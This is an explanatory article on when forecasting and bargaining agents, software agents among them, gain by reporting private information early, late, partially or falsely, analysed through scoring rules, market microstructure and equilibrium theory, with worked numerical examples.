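# Strategic timing and information withholding among forecasting and bargaining agents

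## The problem and the concepts it needs

An agent with private information can gain by choosing when to share it (strategic timing) or by not sharing it (information withholding). The agent may be a person, a firm or software that acts for an owner. Economists and computer scientists have studied the problem mainly in group forecasting, where several agents each hold part of the evidence about a future event, and in bargaining, where each side knows what a deal is worth to itself but has to guess what it is worth to the other. An agent that looks after its own payoff can worsen the group's forecast in the first setting and delay or prevent an agreement in the second.

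Suppose a company asks several forecasting agents for a running probability that a product will launch on time. One agent has read a test report that the others have not seen. If it lowered its forecast immediately, everyone would notice, so it repeats the group's current figure while the others post what they know. It updates its forecast only in the last minute, when it can combine their evidence with its own and nobody has time to respond. The final forecast may be just as accurate, but the company has spent weeks planning around forecasts that left out the test report.

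*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in bargaining. Someone hopes to buy a product for $500, would pay up to $1,000 if pressed, and gives both figures to a buying agent. The agent needs the higher figure to judge when to accept an offer and when to walk away, but a seller's agent that learned it would know how far it could raise the price before losing the sale. The buyer's agent therefore has good reason to hide that figure, and the seller's agent has the same reason to hide its lowest acceptable price, even though they may then haggle longer or miss a deal that would have suited both.

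### Four ways to use private information

A private signal is evidence that only one agent has. Aggregation means combining several agents' private signals into one forecast or price. An agent that cares about its own return can hinder or help aggregation in four ways.

An agent can act early. In forecasting, the motive is usually profit. If two agents hold overlapping evidence and the sponsor pays for new information, the first to report it gets paid. In bargaining, the motive may be commitment. For example, a seller can bind itself to a price so that the buyer must accept it or go without. Whoever runs a forecast will normally welcome early reports. Early commitment in a negotiation has drawbacks as well as benefits, because two parties who commit to incompatible prices have no deal.

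In the launch example, the agent delays its report. The signal does arrive, but the delay harms people who rely on the forecast in the meantime. That harm becomes permanent if the question closes before the agent reports. An agent that abstains never passes its signal on, so even the final forecast lacks it. An agent can also give a vague or partial report, such as a forecast that moves only halfway towards what the agent believes. Chen, Reeves and colleagues (2007) group delay, abstention and partial reports as "strategic reticence" in *Bluffing and Strategic Reticence in Prediction Markets*. The plainer word is withholding, which means not passing on a private signal when one could.

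Bluffing goes further than withholding information, because the agent reports a belief it does not hold in order to mislead others and profit later. An honest forecaster who turns out to be wrong has not bluffed. The difference between bluffing and withholding matters to auditors because a bluff leaves a false report that they can compare with the agent's evidence, whereas a silent agent looks the same whether or not it knows something.

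### Signals, beliefs and equilibrium

To see what a report gives away, one has to know how a signal changes a belief. The standard account is Bayesian updating: multiply the prior probability of each possibility by the probability of the signal under that possibility, then rescale so that the results add up to one. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010), in *Gaming Prediction Markets*, offer a convenient case. A manufacturer has made a batch of products from either high-quality or low-quality materials. A product breaks in its first month with probability 0.01 if the materials are good and 0.1 if they are poor. Let both possibilities start at 0.5. A customer whose product breaks should then put the probability of poor materials at

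0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.91.

A customer whose product survives the month learns much less and should forecast 0.48. If a second customer also has a broken product and sees the first customer's forecast of 0.91, the same arithmetic raises the probability to 0.99. The second customer never saw the first product but could infer the first customer's signal from the forecast alone. An agent that reports honestly therefore reveals its evidence to everyone who reports afterwards.

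Whether it should do so depends on what the others will do, which in turn depends on what they expect of it. Game theorists handle this circularity with the concept of an equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent gains by changing only its own. Since forecasts arrive in sequence, most of the theory uses a stricter version, perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Each agent's choice must be its best one at every stage, given its beliefs, and those beliefs must follow from the others' strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* (2020) points out that the looser definition would allow threats that no agent would carry out.

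The models assume that agents care only about their expected payment, are indifferent to risk, and know in advance how everyone's signals relate to the event. A language model may meet none of these conditions. A designer can use an equilibrium to identify the strategic incentives a scheme creates, but needs experiments to learn whether a given language model acts on them.

### Paying for one forecast, and for many

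Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster maximizes its expected payment by reporting its true belief. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected payment. The logarithmic rule is the usual choice in this field. An agent that reports probability r for an event scores ln r if the event happens and ln(1 − r) if it does not, where ln is the natural logarithm. Scores are never positive, and a sponsor can set the stakes by multiplying them by a constant, conventionally b.

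Take an agent that believes the event has probability q. Its expected score from reporting r is

q ln r + (1 − q) ln(1 − r).

The slope of this expression in r is q/r − (1 − q)/(1 − r), which is positive when r is below q, zero at r = q and negative when r is above q. The honest report, r = q, is therefore the single best one. With q = 0.8, reporting 0.8 honestly yields −0.500 on average, exaggerating to 0.9 yields −0.545, and hedging at 0.6 yields −0.592.

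This is enough when there is one forecaster, but a sponsor that paid several forecasters a full score each would pay repeatedly for the same information. The economist Robin Hanson's solution was the market scoring rule, a prediction market that pays each trader for improving on the previous forecast. The market opens with an initial probability, and anyone may replace the current probability with a new one. Once the outcome is known, the sponsor pays the trader, for each change, the score of the new probability minus the score of the one it replaced. If the change made the forecast worse, the trader owes the difference.

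Here three traders move a forecast from 0.5 to 0.75, with b set to 1:

| Report | Payment if the event happens | Payment if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| First trader: 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.470 | −0.916 |
| Second trader: 0.8 to 0.6 | −0.288 | 0.693 |
| Third trader: 0.6 to 0.75 | 0.223 | −0.470 |
| Total | 0.405 | −0.693 |

Every intermediate score is added once and subtracted once, so the total depends only on the first and last forecasts. With b = 1, if the forecast starts at 0.5 and ends at 0.75, the total is ln(0.75/0.5) = 0.405 if the event happens and ln(0.25/0.5) = −0.693 if it doesn't. In effect each trader pays the previous trader's score, as *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) puts it, and the sponsor pays only the final one. If the market starts with equal probabilities for N outcomes, the sponsor can lose at most b ln N, or 0.693b for a yes-or-no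 question, however many agents report.

The subsidy gives traders a reason to trade. In a market without one, where each trader can win only what another loses, rational traders who start from the same prior would not trade at all, because each would take an offer as a sign that the other knows something. Chen and colleagues note in *Gaming Prediction Markets* that with a subsidised market maker, even a lone trader has a reason to reveal what it knows.

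### Why the honesty result can fail after a second report

For a trader who reports once, the subtracted score is already fixed, so the market scoring rule gives the same incentive as the plain scoring rule. If a trader reports twice, the score subtracted from its second payment belongs to someone who reported in between and was influenced by the first report. A misleading first report lowers the trader's expected payment for that report, but it may distort the next forecast so much that the trader earns more overall by correcting it than by reporting honestly both times.

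Chen and colleagues show this with two coins in *Bluffing and Strategic Reticence in Prediction Markets*. Alice sees one coin, Bob sees the other, and the market forecasts the probability that both landed heads. Alice reports, then Bob, then Alice again. Suppose the coins are fair, so the market opens at 0.25, and Alice sees tails. She then knows that the coins did not both land heads. If she moves the forecast to 0, she earns ln(1/0.75), or 0.288, and no one can improve the forecast further.

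Alternatively, she can pretend to have heads and move the forecast to 0.5, for a loss of 0.405. If Bob has tails, he moves it to 0 and she keeps the loss. If Bob has heads and trusts her, he moves it to 1. Alice then moves it to 0, and the logarithmic rule awards her an infinite payment for correcting a forecast that was certain and wrong. The payment is infinite only because Bob was completely sure, but bluffing can be more profitable than honesty even when he is not. If he moves only to 0.9, Alice's correction earns 2.303 in the half of cases where he has heads, and her average return from the bluff is 0.746, compared with 0.288 from telling the truth.

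A rational Bob would not be so trusting. When Chen and colleagues allow Alice only two first moves, an honest report or a pretence of heads, there is an equilibrium in which she mixes them. With fair coins, their formula has her report honestly two-thirds of the time and otherwise pretend to have heads, whatever she has seen. If Bob has heads and Alice appears to have them too, he moves to 0.75. An Alice with tails then earns 0.288 on average from either move, so she has no reason to prefer one. Bob's suspicion removes the profit from bluffing, but it also makes the forecast in the middle of the game less accurate, because he moves only to 0.75 even when both coins are heads.

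Restricting Alice to two moves affects the result. In *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act*, Gao, Zhang and Chen (2013) let her report any probability and find that, with independent signals like these, she reveals nothing until Bob has finished. They also prove that the closing forecast contains all the private signals in any equilibrium of their model, because each trader's last report can be treated as a one-off, where honesty is best. Forecasts before the close can still lack the information traders are withholding. The guarantee requires every trader to take their last turn, and the order of reports to be fixed and commonly known, as the model assumes.

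### Payment as uncertainty removed

One more fact about the logarithmic rule makes it possible to calculate what a signal is worth at each moment. Entropy measures how uncertain a forecast is. For an event with probability p it equals

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.693 nats, and a certainty has none. Apart from the sign, the formula is the expected score of an honest forecaster: someone who believes p and reports p expects to score −H(p). A market scoring rule pays the score after a report minus the score before it. If the forecast starts at what everyone believes without the new signal, and the agent reports honestly, its expected payment is therefore the entropy before the report minus the average entropy after it. With b set to 1, an agent earns one unit of money for each nat of uncertainty that it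 removes.

In the two-coin market, the opening forecast of 0.25 has an entropy of 0.562 nats. If Alice reports her coin honestly, the forecast moves to 0.5 half the time, with an entropy of 0.693, and to 0 the other half, with an entropy of 0. The average is 0.347, so her report removes 0.216 nats on average, and she can expect to earn that much. Bob's report then settles the question, so he can expect to earn the remaining 0.347. He expects to earn more than Alice from the same kind of coin flip because he reports second, and this advantage is the source of the gains from waiting.

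The equality holds on average over the possible signals, but can fail for a particular one. When Alice sees heads, her report raises the uncertainty about the outcome from 0.562 to 0.693 nats, yet she expects a profit of 0.144. The expected profit for a given signal is the relative entropy between the new forecast and the old, which measures how far apart the two probability distributions are and is never negative. Other proper scoring rules correspond to other measures of uncertainty, so a designer who changes the scoring rule also changes what each signal is worth. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, work with this general family of scoring rules.

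### Agents that already forecast and bargain

Software agents now do both jobs well enough for these incentives to matter. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs regular tournaments in which AI bots and professional forecasters answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap well within chance (p = 0.935). The bots had trailed by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. When the organiser instead pooled all 274 bots, they scored 12.08 points below the professionals, more than half the 2025 gap.

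Withholding is unlikely to have caused that shortfall. A pool of every bot also did worse than a small team of the best bots in the spring season, and Metaculus's analysis pointed to the weaker forecasters that a larger pool includes. The tournament's design also leaves little room for strategic timing. The organisers hid the professionals' forecasts so that bots could not copy them, and Metaculus says its standard tournaments do not require bots to update their forecasts. Its Market Pulse contests do require continuous updating, so a bot must repeatedly decide how much of what it knows to include in its current forecast.

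Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is the nearest thing to a field trial of bargaining agents. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 employees, gave each a budget of $100, and had its model Claude interview them about what they would sell, what they wanted to buy and at what prices. The company then put each employee's answers into the instructions of a Claude agent that bargained for them. The agents posted listings and haggled for a week in an office chat channel without any human approval. In the run whose deals the employees carried out with real goods, the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

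Every agent in that market had the information its counterpart would most have liked to see, and some revealed it. One buyer's agent announced that it had up to $100 for the right bicycle. The seller's agent asked for about $75, and they settled on $65. It is hard to say whether the announcement made the buyer pay more, since every participant had the same budget.

Anthropic varied the quality of the agents in parallel runs that mixed two models. The stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, obtained $2.68 more than Claude Haiku 4.5 when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying, against a median price of $12. The people Haiku represented rated their deals as just as fair. People's satisfaction is thus a poor guide to how well their agent bargained, and presumably also to whether it revealed too much, though Anthropic did not set out to measure disclosure.

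## Working out whether agents gain by reporting early or late

A designer can often predict when an agent will report by comparing what the agent would earn from its evidence before and after a rival reports. In the smallest game where this question arises, Alice reports, then Bob, then Alice again, under the logarithmic market scoring rule. Bob moves only once, so he does best to report honestly, whatever he believes about Alice. Alice has no moves after her second report, so she does best to be honest there too. Her only real decision is how much to reveal in her first report.

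Suppose that Alice can work out Bob's signal from his report. The final forecast will then reflect both signals whatever she reported first, so Alice's and Bob's expected payoffs add up to a fixed total, equal to the entropy that the two signals together remove. Alice's best first report is therefore the one that minimizes Bob's expected payoff.

### Two coins: Alice gains by waiting

In the earlier example of two fair coins and the event "both heads", Alice earns 0.216 nats on average by revealing first, which leaves 0.347 for Bob.

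If she leaves the forecast at 0.25 instead, Bob reports his coin and collects the 0.216. Half the time he has tails and moves the forecast to 0, which leaves Alice nothing to earn. The other half he has heads and moves it to 0.5. Alice's coin then decides the outcome, so reporting it removes the remaining 0.693 nats of uncertainty. Her average is 0.5 × 0.693 = 0.347, which is 0.131 more than she would earn by reporting first.

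### Two noisy signals: Alice gains by hurrying

Now suppose the event has even odds, and Alice and Bob each get a signal that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. A favourable signal moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.8, and an unfavourable one moves it to 0.2. Either way the entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.500, so Alice earns 0.193 by revealing first.

If she waits, Bob earns that 0.193. Her signal agrees with his with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two favourable signals put the forecast at 0.64/0.68 = 0.941, two unfavourable ones put it at 0.059, and in both cases the entropy is 0.224. With probability 0.32 the signals conflict, cancel out and return the forecast to 0.5, where the entropy is 0.693. The average entropy after both reports is

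0.68 × 0.224 + 0.32 × 0.693 = 0.374.

Alice therefore earns 0.500 − 0.374 = 0.126 by reporting late. This is about a third less than she could have earned by not waiting, because Bob has already revealed to the market much of what she knows.

| Expected payment to Alice, in nats | Reveals first | Waits for Bob | Change from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two coins, event is "both heads" | 0.216 | 0.347 | +0.131 |
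| Two signals, each right 80% of the time | 0.193 | 0.126 | −0.066 |

The last column uses unrounded figures. Signals are substitutes if each is worth less once the other is known, as with the two noisy signals, and this gives agents a reason to report early. They are complements if each is worth more once the other is known, as with the coins, and agents then have a reason to wait.

### Why correlation between signals decides the matter

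Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, turn this comparison into a formula. Let A and B be the two signals and W the outcome. Mutual information, written I(A;W), is the average amount by which learning A reduces the uncertainty about W. Conditional mutual information, I(A;W|B), is the same reduction for someone who already has B. Under the logarithmic rule, Alice expects to earn I(A;W) if she reveals first and I(A;W|B) if she reveals after Bob. The difference can be written in two ways:

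I(A;W) − I(A;W|B) = I(A;B) − I(A;B|W).

The left side is what Alice gains by going first. The right side is how strongly the two signals are related in general, minus how strongly they are related among cases with the same outcome. For the noisy signals, the first term on the right is 0.066, because the signals agree 68% of the time, and the second is zero, because the errors are independent. For the coins, the first term is zero, because the coins are independent. The second is 0.131, because if you know that the coins did not both land heads and you see heads on one, you know that the other is tails. The difference is therefore negative, which favours waiting.

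Alice therefore never gains by waiting if the signals are independent given the outcome, and never gains by reporting early if they are unconditionally independent. Kong and Schoenebeck show that in both cases she also can't do better by revealing part of her signal before Bob reports and the rest afterward. In the first case, whatever she holds back would have earned at least as much before Bob's report. In the second, whatever she reveals early would have earned at least as much after it.

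This proof assumes that agents may hide information but not lie, and that they announce both a probability and the information they are revealing. It shows that racing and delaying are equilibria in their respective cases, and it extends to any number of agents. It does not determine whether other equilibria exist.

### What changes when agents may lie

In *Gaming Prediction Markets*, Chen and colleagues allowed agents to lie. According to Gao and colleagues' summary, when signals are independent given the outcome, agents report honestly as soon as they can in every perfect Bayesian equilibrium, whether the market has a finite or an infinite number of rounds. When signals are unconditionally independent, reporting honestly at once is not an equilibrium, but Chen and colleagues did not establish what agents would do instead.

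*Bluffing and Strategic Reticence in Prediction Markets*, an earlier paper by Chen and colleagues, contains a proof that can be used to calculate how much a lie reduces Alice's expected gain when signals are independent given the outcome. The reduction equals the relative entropy between two distributions of Bob's signal: the one implied by Alice's true signal and the one implied by the signal she pretends to have. In the 80% example, an Alice with favourable evidence expects Bob's to be favourable with probability 0.68. If she pretends her evidence is unfavourable, the implied probability is 0.32. The relative entropy is 0.271 nats, enough to turn her expected gain of 0.193 into a loss of about 0.08, even if Bob believes her completely. The false report lowers her score when she makes it, and Bob's own evidence tends to move the forecast back towards the truth before she can gain from correcting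 it.

Gao and colleagues answered the question that *Gaming Prediction Markets* had left open, for games with a finite number of turns. With two agents, the one who reports last waits until the other has finished. With more agents, each one withholds its signal until the agent who finishes just before it has taken its last turn. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol report in that order, twice round. Bob withholds his signal until the fifth report and Carol withholds hers until the sixth. Alice finishes first, so she may reveal hers at either of her turns. In the worst equilibrium she waits for her second turn, and the forecast does not move until the fourth report.

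Besides a fixed and known order, the theorem requires that every signal change the forecast whatever the other signals are, and that different combinations of signals produce different forecasts. The coin game narrowly fails this condition, because once one coin is tails, the other no longer affects the forecast. Kong and Schoenebeck's argument does cover the coin game, and in any case the payoffs calculated above are higher for waiting.

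### Evidence that fits neither pattern

Most real evidence is not independent, either outright or given the outcome. Chen and Waggoner therefore define substitutes and complements by the value of information, which they measure as the expected score of an honest forecaster who has it. Two signals are substitutes if the value of adding one shrinks as more of the other becomes known. In the strongest version of the definition, "more of the other" includes any partial or noisy summary of it, because a strategic agent could choose to report such a summary.

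Under this definition, if signals are strict substitutes in the strong sense, agents rush to reveal them in every equilibrium, whoever holds which signals and whatever the order of turns. If signals are not strong substitutes, then for some order of turns, no perfect Bayesian equilibrium has every agent rushing. The same two results hold for complements, with delaying in place of rushing. Chen and Waggoner, too, need to assume that agents can infer one another's signals from honest reports.

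Whether signals are substitutes depends on the scoring rule as well as the evidence. Chen and Waggoner found that, apart from trivial cases, essentially no signals are substitutes under every rule. They also showed that a designer cannot always find a rule that makes given signals substitutes, so changing the rewards alone cannot always remove the gain from waiting.

*Bluffing and Strategic Reticence in Prediction Markets* gives an example of how much the payment rule matters. In a dynamic parimutuel market, traders buy shares in an outcome at changing prices, and the holders of winning shares divide all the money wagered. Suppose the market stands at 0.5, Alice believes the event has a probability p above 0.5, and a trader who knows the outcome will trade after her. She moves the market only to p², or leaves it alone if p² is below 0.5. With a belief of 0.8 she moves it to 0.64, and with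 a belief of 0.7 she does not trade. Under the logarithmic market scoring rule, she would have reported her belief in both cases if she had only one turn.

### When Alice should reveal only part of her signal

A single agent can hold both kinds of evidence. Chen and Waggoner describe two agents who have the same news about one question and each hold half of the answer to another. Neither half is useful alone. Each agent would want to publish the shared news before its rival does, and to keep its half of the answer until its rival has published the other half.

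Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) showed in *Optimizing Bayesian Information Revelation Strategy in Prediction Markets* that an agent can do best by partially revealing even a yes-or-no signal. In their model, Alice commits in advance to a rule for how often she sends each message given each signal. Bob knows the rule but not her signal. The paper computes her best rule for three examples in which her signal, Bob's signal and the outcome each have two possible values. She should reveal everything at once in one example, nothing in another, and only part in the third. In that third example, she always sends the same message for one signal. For the other, she sends a different message 82% of the time and the first message otherwise.

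The probabilities listed for that third example imply that Alice would earn 0.127 nats by revealing everything first, 0.119 by waiting and 0.140 by following the partial rule. A designer who compared only the first two options would expect her to reveal everything first, but she does better by revealing only part of her information.

An agent is free to change its mind, so the assumption that it commits to a rule may need justifying. Kong and Schoenebeck argue that over many rounds, other traders learn what an agent's messages really mean. *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* gives a more formal justification. Alice's best committed rule is also, to within a negligible error, part of an equilibrium in the ordinary market, where she makes no commitment.

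### How bluffing pays, and what limits it

Complements make bluffing tempting, because a rival who has been misled can leave a large error for the bluffer to correct. In the coin game, an Alice with tails who pretends to have heads loses 0.405 at once and can recover it only if Bob has heads. If he then moves to some probability x, her correction earns ln(1/(1 − x)), so her average return is

−0.405 + 0.5 ln(1/(1 − x)).

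The bluff beats an honest first report, which earns Alice 0.288, only if Bob sets x above 0.75. It beats silence, which earns her 0.347, only if he sets x above 0.778. When Bob has heads, x is the probability he gives to Alice having heads too, so bluffing is her best plan only if he is more than 77.8% sure that her report is honest.

If Bob knows how often Alice bluffs, he will not trust her that much. In the earlier equilibrium with only two opening moves, he moves to 0.75, and Alice earns less than she would by keeping quiet. Her report of 0.5 also lets others profit. She has heads in only three-quarters of the cases where she makes that report, so it implies a probability of 0.375. Anyone who knew her strategy could earn 0.032 nats by moving the forecast there, without any evidence about either coin.

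Gao and colleagues show that Alice cannot make such a free profit if she may report any probability. In equilibrium, each of her reports must equal the probability that an outsider who knew her strategy would infer from it. If she sometimes disguises one signal as another, her report must account for this, which makes it less informative but not misleading. Rational rivals who know one another's strategies should therefore expect more withholding than bluffing. Bluffing can work only against a rival who is naive or has not yet seen enough of the bluffer's reports to discount them.

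### A laboratory test

In *Aggregation and Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Jian and Sami (2012) tested these predictions on people trading in laboratory markets that used the market scoring rule. They gave some groups signals that were unconditionally independent and others signals that were independent given the outcome. They also varied whether people traded in a fixed order that everyone knew.

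Gao and colleagues report that participants behaved as *Gaming Prediction Markets* predicted when the sequence was fixed and known, and take the experiment to suggest that strategic behaviour depends on whether traders reason about what the others know, which is easier when everyone can see who will report next. Jian and Sami also found that markets with a fixed sequence aggregated information more accurately. The two findings are compatible, since an agent that delays still reports by its last turn. A sponsor that uses only the closing forecast may therefore benefit from a known order, even if that order encourages delay.

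### Estimating the relation in practice

The easiest first step is to sketch what causes what. *The Structure of Signals* (Wellman, Hong and Page, 2012) distinguishes signals that the outcome generates from signals that help cause it. If several agents measure the same underlying fact with separate errors, their signals are typically independent given that fact, and so are substitutes. If each agent instead observes a different factor that helps determine the outcome, the factors may be independent beforehand but become related once the outcome is known, which makes the signals complements.

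In the product launch example, suppose three agents each interview a different engineer about whether the product is ready. Their evidence largely overlaps, so a designer should expect early reports. Now suppose the launch depends on the software, the factory and the safety licence, and each agent follows a different one. Their evidence then interlocks, as in the coin example, and each agent would like to hear from the other two before reporting.

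The sketch can mislead when causes are correlated with one another, or when an agent sees a mixture of causes and symptoms. A designer with a record of resolved questions can check it by obtaining four forecasts for each question: one from the base rate, one from A's evidence alone, one from B's alone and one from both together. Call their average logarithmic scores S₀, S_A, S_B and S_AB. What A gains by reporting first is then

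(S_A − S₀) − (S_AB − S_B).

A positive result suggests substitutes and a negative one suggests complements. In the 80% example the scores are −0.693, −0.500, −0.500 and −0.374, which gives the 0.066 above. With software agents, the designer can produce all four forecasts by running copies of the same agent on different sets of documents. The copies must not see one another's forecasts. They must also combine evidence well, because a forecaster that combines the two sets poorly will lower S_AB and make complements look like substitutes.

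Small samples will not settle close cases. Chen and Waggoner give a bound on how many random cases, drawn from a known probability model, are enough to estimate the value of a set of signals. For a yes-or-no question under the logarithmic rule, about 355 cases are enough to come within 0.05 nats with 95% confidence, and about 2,200 to come within 0.02. The formula combines three estimated scores, so errors of 0.02 in each could add up to 0.06, almost the whole difference in the 80% example. Using the same questions for all four forecasts should cancel some of the noise, but a designer should still treat a result near zero as undecided.

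A clearly positive result does not rule out partial revelation either, as Kong and Schoenebeck's third example shows. The designer can check for it by repeating the comparison with summaries or extracts of A's evidence instead of all of it. With many agents, there are too many combinations to test them all, so it is more practical to start with the pairs whose evidence matters most to the forecast.

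### What goes wrong when agents misjudge the relation

An agent that mistakes substitutes for complements will wait when it should report early. In the 80% example, Alice loses 0.066 nats by waiting, and people relying on the forecast go without her evidence until she reports. In the coin game, she loses 0.131 nats by making the opposite mistake, but the sponsor benefits by getting her evidence earlier.

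Agents can also misread reports. Suppose Alice and Bob have read the same source, which is right 80% of the time, but Bob thinks their sources are independent. Alice reports 0.8. Bob counts the evidence twice and moves the forecast to 0.941, which gives him an expected loss of 0.115 nats. If Alice knows they share a source, she can expect to gain the same amount by moving the forecast back to 0.8. If she shares his mistake, the forecast stays overconfident.

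Agreement can also mislead a sponsor. In an example from Kong and Schoenebeck, Alice and Bob each see one of two fair coins, and a market asks whether the coins landed differently. One coin alone gives no information about the answer, so both report 0.5 and appear to agree, although together they know the answer. This cannot happen when signals are independent given the outcome. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that, in that case, if each of n agents could remove at most ε nats of uncertainty by revealing its remaining evidence, all of them together could remove at most nε. A sponsor can therefore take agreement as a sign that the agents have pooled their evidence only if it has reason to believe that the evidence consists of substitutes.

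Some agents may not have definite probabilities for the relation. *Information Aggregation Under Ambiguity* (Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis, 2019) studies traders who have imprecise beliefs and are ambiguity averse, meaning that they dislike bets whose odds they do not know. It uses contracts that would lead traders with precise beliefs to pool their information. With ambiguity-averse traders in the market, pooling could fail, and the opening price, set by a market maker with no information, could affect how much information the traders pooled. The paper's experiment with prediction markets supported both conclusions. A sponsor whose agents are unsure how their evidence fits together should therefore not assume that an arbitrary opening forecast will no longer affect the forecast at the close.

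## How quickly informed traders let a price reveal what they know

Under a market scoring rule, the sponsor pays for information. Most markets have no sponsor, so an informed trader can profit only at someone else's expense. How much the trader reveals depends on who is willing to lose money and on how the market turns orders into prices. Economists call the study of these trading rules market microstructure. A designer can use its models to measure withholding by comparing the price at any moment with the price that would hold if every trader published its private signal.

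### Why informed agents may refuse to trade

Suppose an asset will pay the sum of two amounts, each equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $50. Alice owns the asset and knows the first amount, Bob knows the second, and they can trade at $50, the asset's average value. If Alice considered only her own amount, she would sell whenever it was below $25. Bob can work this out, so if she offers to sell, he should expect her amount to average $12.50 and buy only if his own is above $37.50. Alice can work that out too. Bob's amount averages $43.75 when he is willing to buy, so she should sell only if hers is below $6.25. Another round of this reasoning lowers her limit to $1.56, and further rounds keep lowering it until they do not trade at all.

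This is an instance of the no-trade theorem, which Milgrom and Stokey (1982) proved in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*. The theorem assumes that traders share a common prior, have no reason to trade except their information, and all know that they are all rational. It does not rule out ordinary commerce, such as the sales in Anthropic's Project Deal, where employees valued the same goods differently and so both sides could gain.

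Speculative markets need some people who trade for reasons other than information about the asset's value, such as a need for cash, a wish to insure against a loss or too much faith in a hunch. Economists call them noise traders. They lose money on average, and informed traders can earn what they lose. Chen and colleagues note that the subsidy in a market scoring rule takes the place of noise traders. An operator who puts capable agents into an unsubsidised market, and gives them no other reason to trade, should therefore expect little trading and little aggregation of information. If such a market is busy, some of the agents are probably not considering why others want to trade with them.

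### Why a lone informed trader reveals half of what it knows

Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, worked out how much an informed trader reveals when noise traders are present. A single insider knows the asset's value v. Everyone else knows only that v is normally distributed with mean p₀ and standard deviation σᵥ. The insider orders x shares and the noise traders together order u (negative orders are sales), where u is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σᵤ. Market makers see the total, y = x + u, but cannot tell who ordered what. Competition forces them to set the price at the asset's expected value given y.

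Suppose they use a straight-line rule, p = p₀ + λy, where λ is the price impact of one share. The noise orders average zero, so the insider expects a profit of

(v − p₀ − λx)x.

The insider's expected profit is highest at x = (v − p₀)/(2λ). The insider therefore orders β = 1/(2λ) shares for each dollar of mispricing.

Market makers can work out β, and use it to estimate v from the total order. The slope of the best estimate is the covariance of v and y divided by the variance of y:

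λ = βσᵥ² / (β²σᵥ² + σᵤ²).

Solving the two equations together gives β = σᵤ/σᵥ and λ = σᵥ/(2σᵤ).

If the asset's value has a standard deviation of $2 and noise orders have a standard deviation of 100 shares, the price impact is 2/200, or one cent per share, and the insider orders 50 shares per dollar of mispricing. If the market expects $50 and the insider knows the asset is worth $53, it buys 150 shares. That raises the price to $51.50 on average, so it expects to make $1.50 a share, or $225. If it bought 300 shares, it would push the average price to $53 and expect to make nothing. Averaged over all possible values, the insider's expected profit is σᵥσᵤ/2, or $100, which equals the noise traders' expected loss.

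The price reveals half of the insider's information, in the sense that seeing it reduces the variance of the value from 4 to 2. The insider's order has a standard deviation of βσᵥ = σᵤ, the same as the noise, so half the variance of the total order is information. The price is equally informative at any level of noise, because if noise trading doubles, the insider doubles its orders too, which also doubles its profit. Kyle notes that this would no longer hold if the insider disliked risk.

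An agent with only one turn in a market scoring rule moves the price all the way to its belief, whereas Kyle's insider, who also has one turn, moves it only halfway. The difference comes from how each market charges for shares. Kyle's insider pays the final price for every share, so buying one more raises the cost of all the others. As *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (Ostrovsky, 2012) explains, a market scoring rule can operate as an automated market maker that sells each share at the current price. Buying another share then doesn't raise the cost of earlier ones, so the agent gains by buying until the price equals its belief. A designer who wants full revelation from a trader with a single turn should therefore charge for each share at the price when it is sold.

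### What changes when the insider can trade again

With several rounds of trading, the insider has to consider how each order will affect later prices. The table applies Kyle's equations to the same example, with the same total amount of noise trading over the day. Percentages are shares of the initial variance.

| Trading rounds | Revealed by midday | Still private at the close | Insider's expected profit |
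|---|---|---|---|
| One, at the close | 0% | 50% | $100 |
| Two, at midday and at the close | 31% | 35% | $124 |
| Continuous trading | 50% | 0% | $200 |

Because the insider can trade again, it holds back more at midday than it would in a single round, revealing 31% of its information instead of 50%. It then reveals half of what remains. With continuous trading, its information enters the price at a steady rate and is all there by the close. In this model, an operator who collects orders into a few batches would get a less accurate closing price but reduce the noise traders' losses.

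Although information enters the price at a steady rate, the insider trades more aggressively as the day goes on. The insider starts at a pace of 50 shares a day per dollar of mispricing, which rises to 500 with a tenth of the day left. Little mispricing remains by then, so the insider's orders do not flood the market.

Kyle explains the steady rate by arguing that price impact must stay constant in equilibrium. If price impact were going to rise, the insider would use all its information at once, while trading was cheap. If it were going to fall, the insider could profit by bluffing. It could trade a few shares early to push the price the wrong way, then trade many shares at the false price once each share moved the price less.

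A sponsor can create that second opportunity by accident. Suppose a logarithmic market scoring rule has stakes of b = 1, and an agent agrees with the current forecast of 0.8. Moving the forecast to 0.5 costs the agent 0.193 on average. If the sponsor doubles b before the agent's next turn and nobody else has corrected the forecast, the agent expects to earn 0.386 by moving it back. A sponsor who wants to increase the subsidy as the close approaches should allow for this incentive to mislead.

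### Rivals race to use what they share

A lone insider can trade slowly because nobody else will use its information. In the one-round model, when M traders all know the value v, each orders (v − p₀)/((M + 1)λ) shares, and together they reveal M/(M + 1) of the variance. Two traders reveal two-thirds of it and nine reveal 90%. In the running example, two traders earn $94 between them, compared with the $100 they could share if they traded as one, because each ignores the harm its orders do to the other's profit.

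Competition between informed traders is stronger when they trade repeatedly. *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition* (Holden and Subrahmanyam, 1992) extends Kyle's many-round model to two or more traders with the same information. It shows that most of this information enters the price very quickly, and that all of it enters immediately as the time between rounds shrinks to zero. A trader that planned to spread its orders over the day would find that its rival had already moved the price. In the terms used earlier, identical signals are perfect substitutes, because each is worthless once the price reflects the other.

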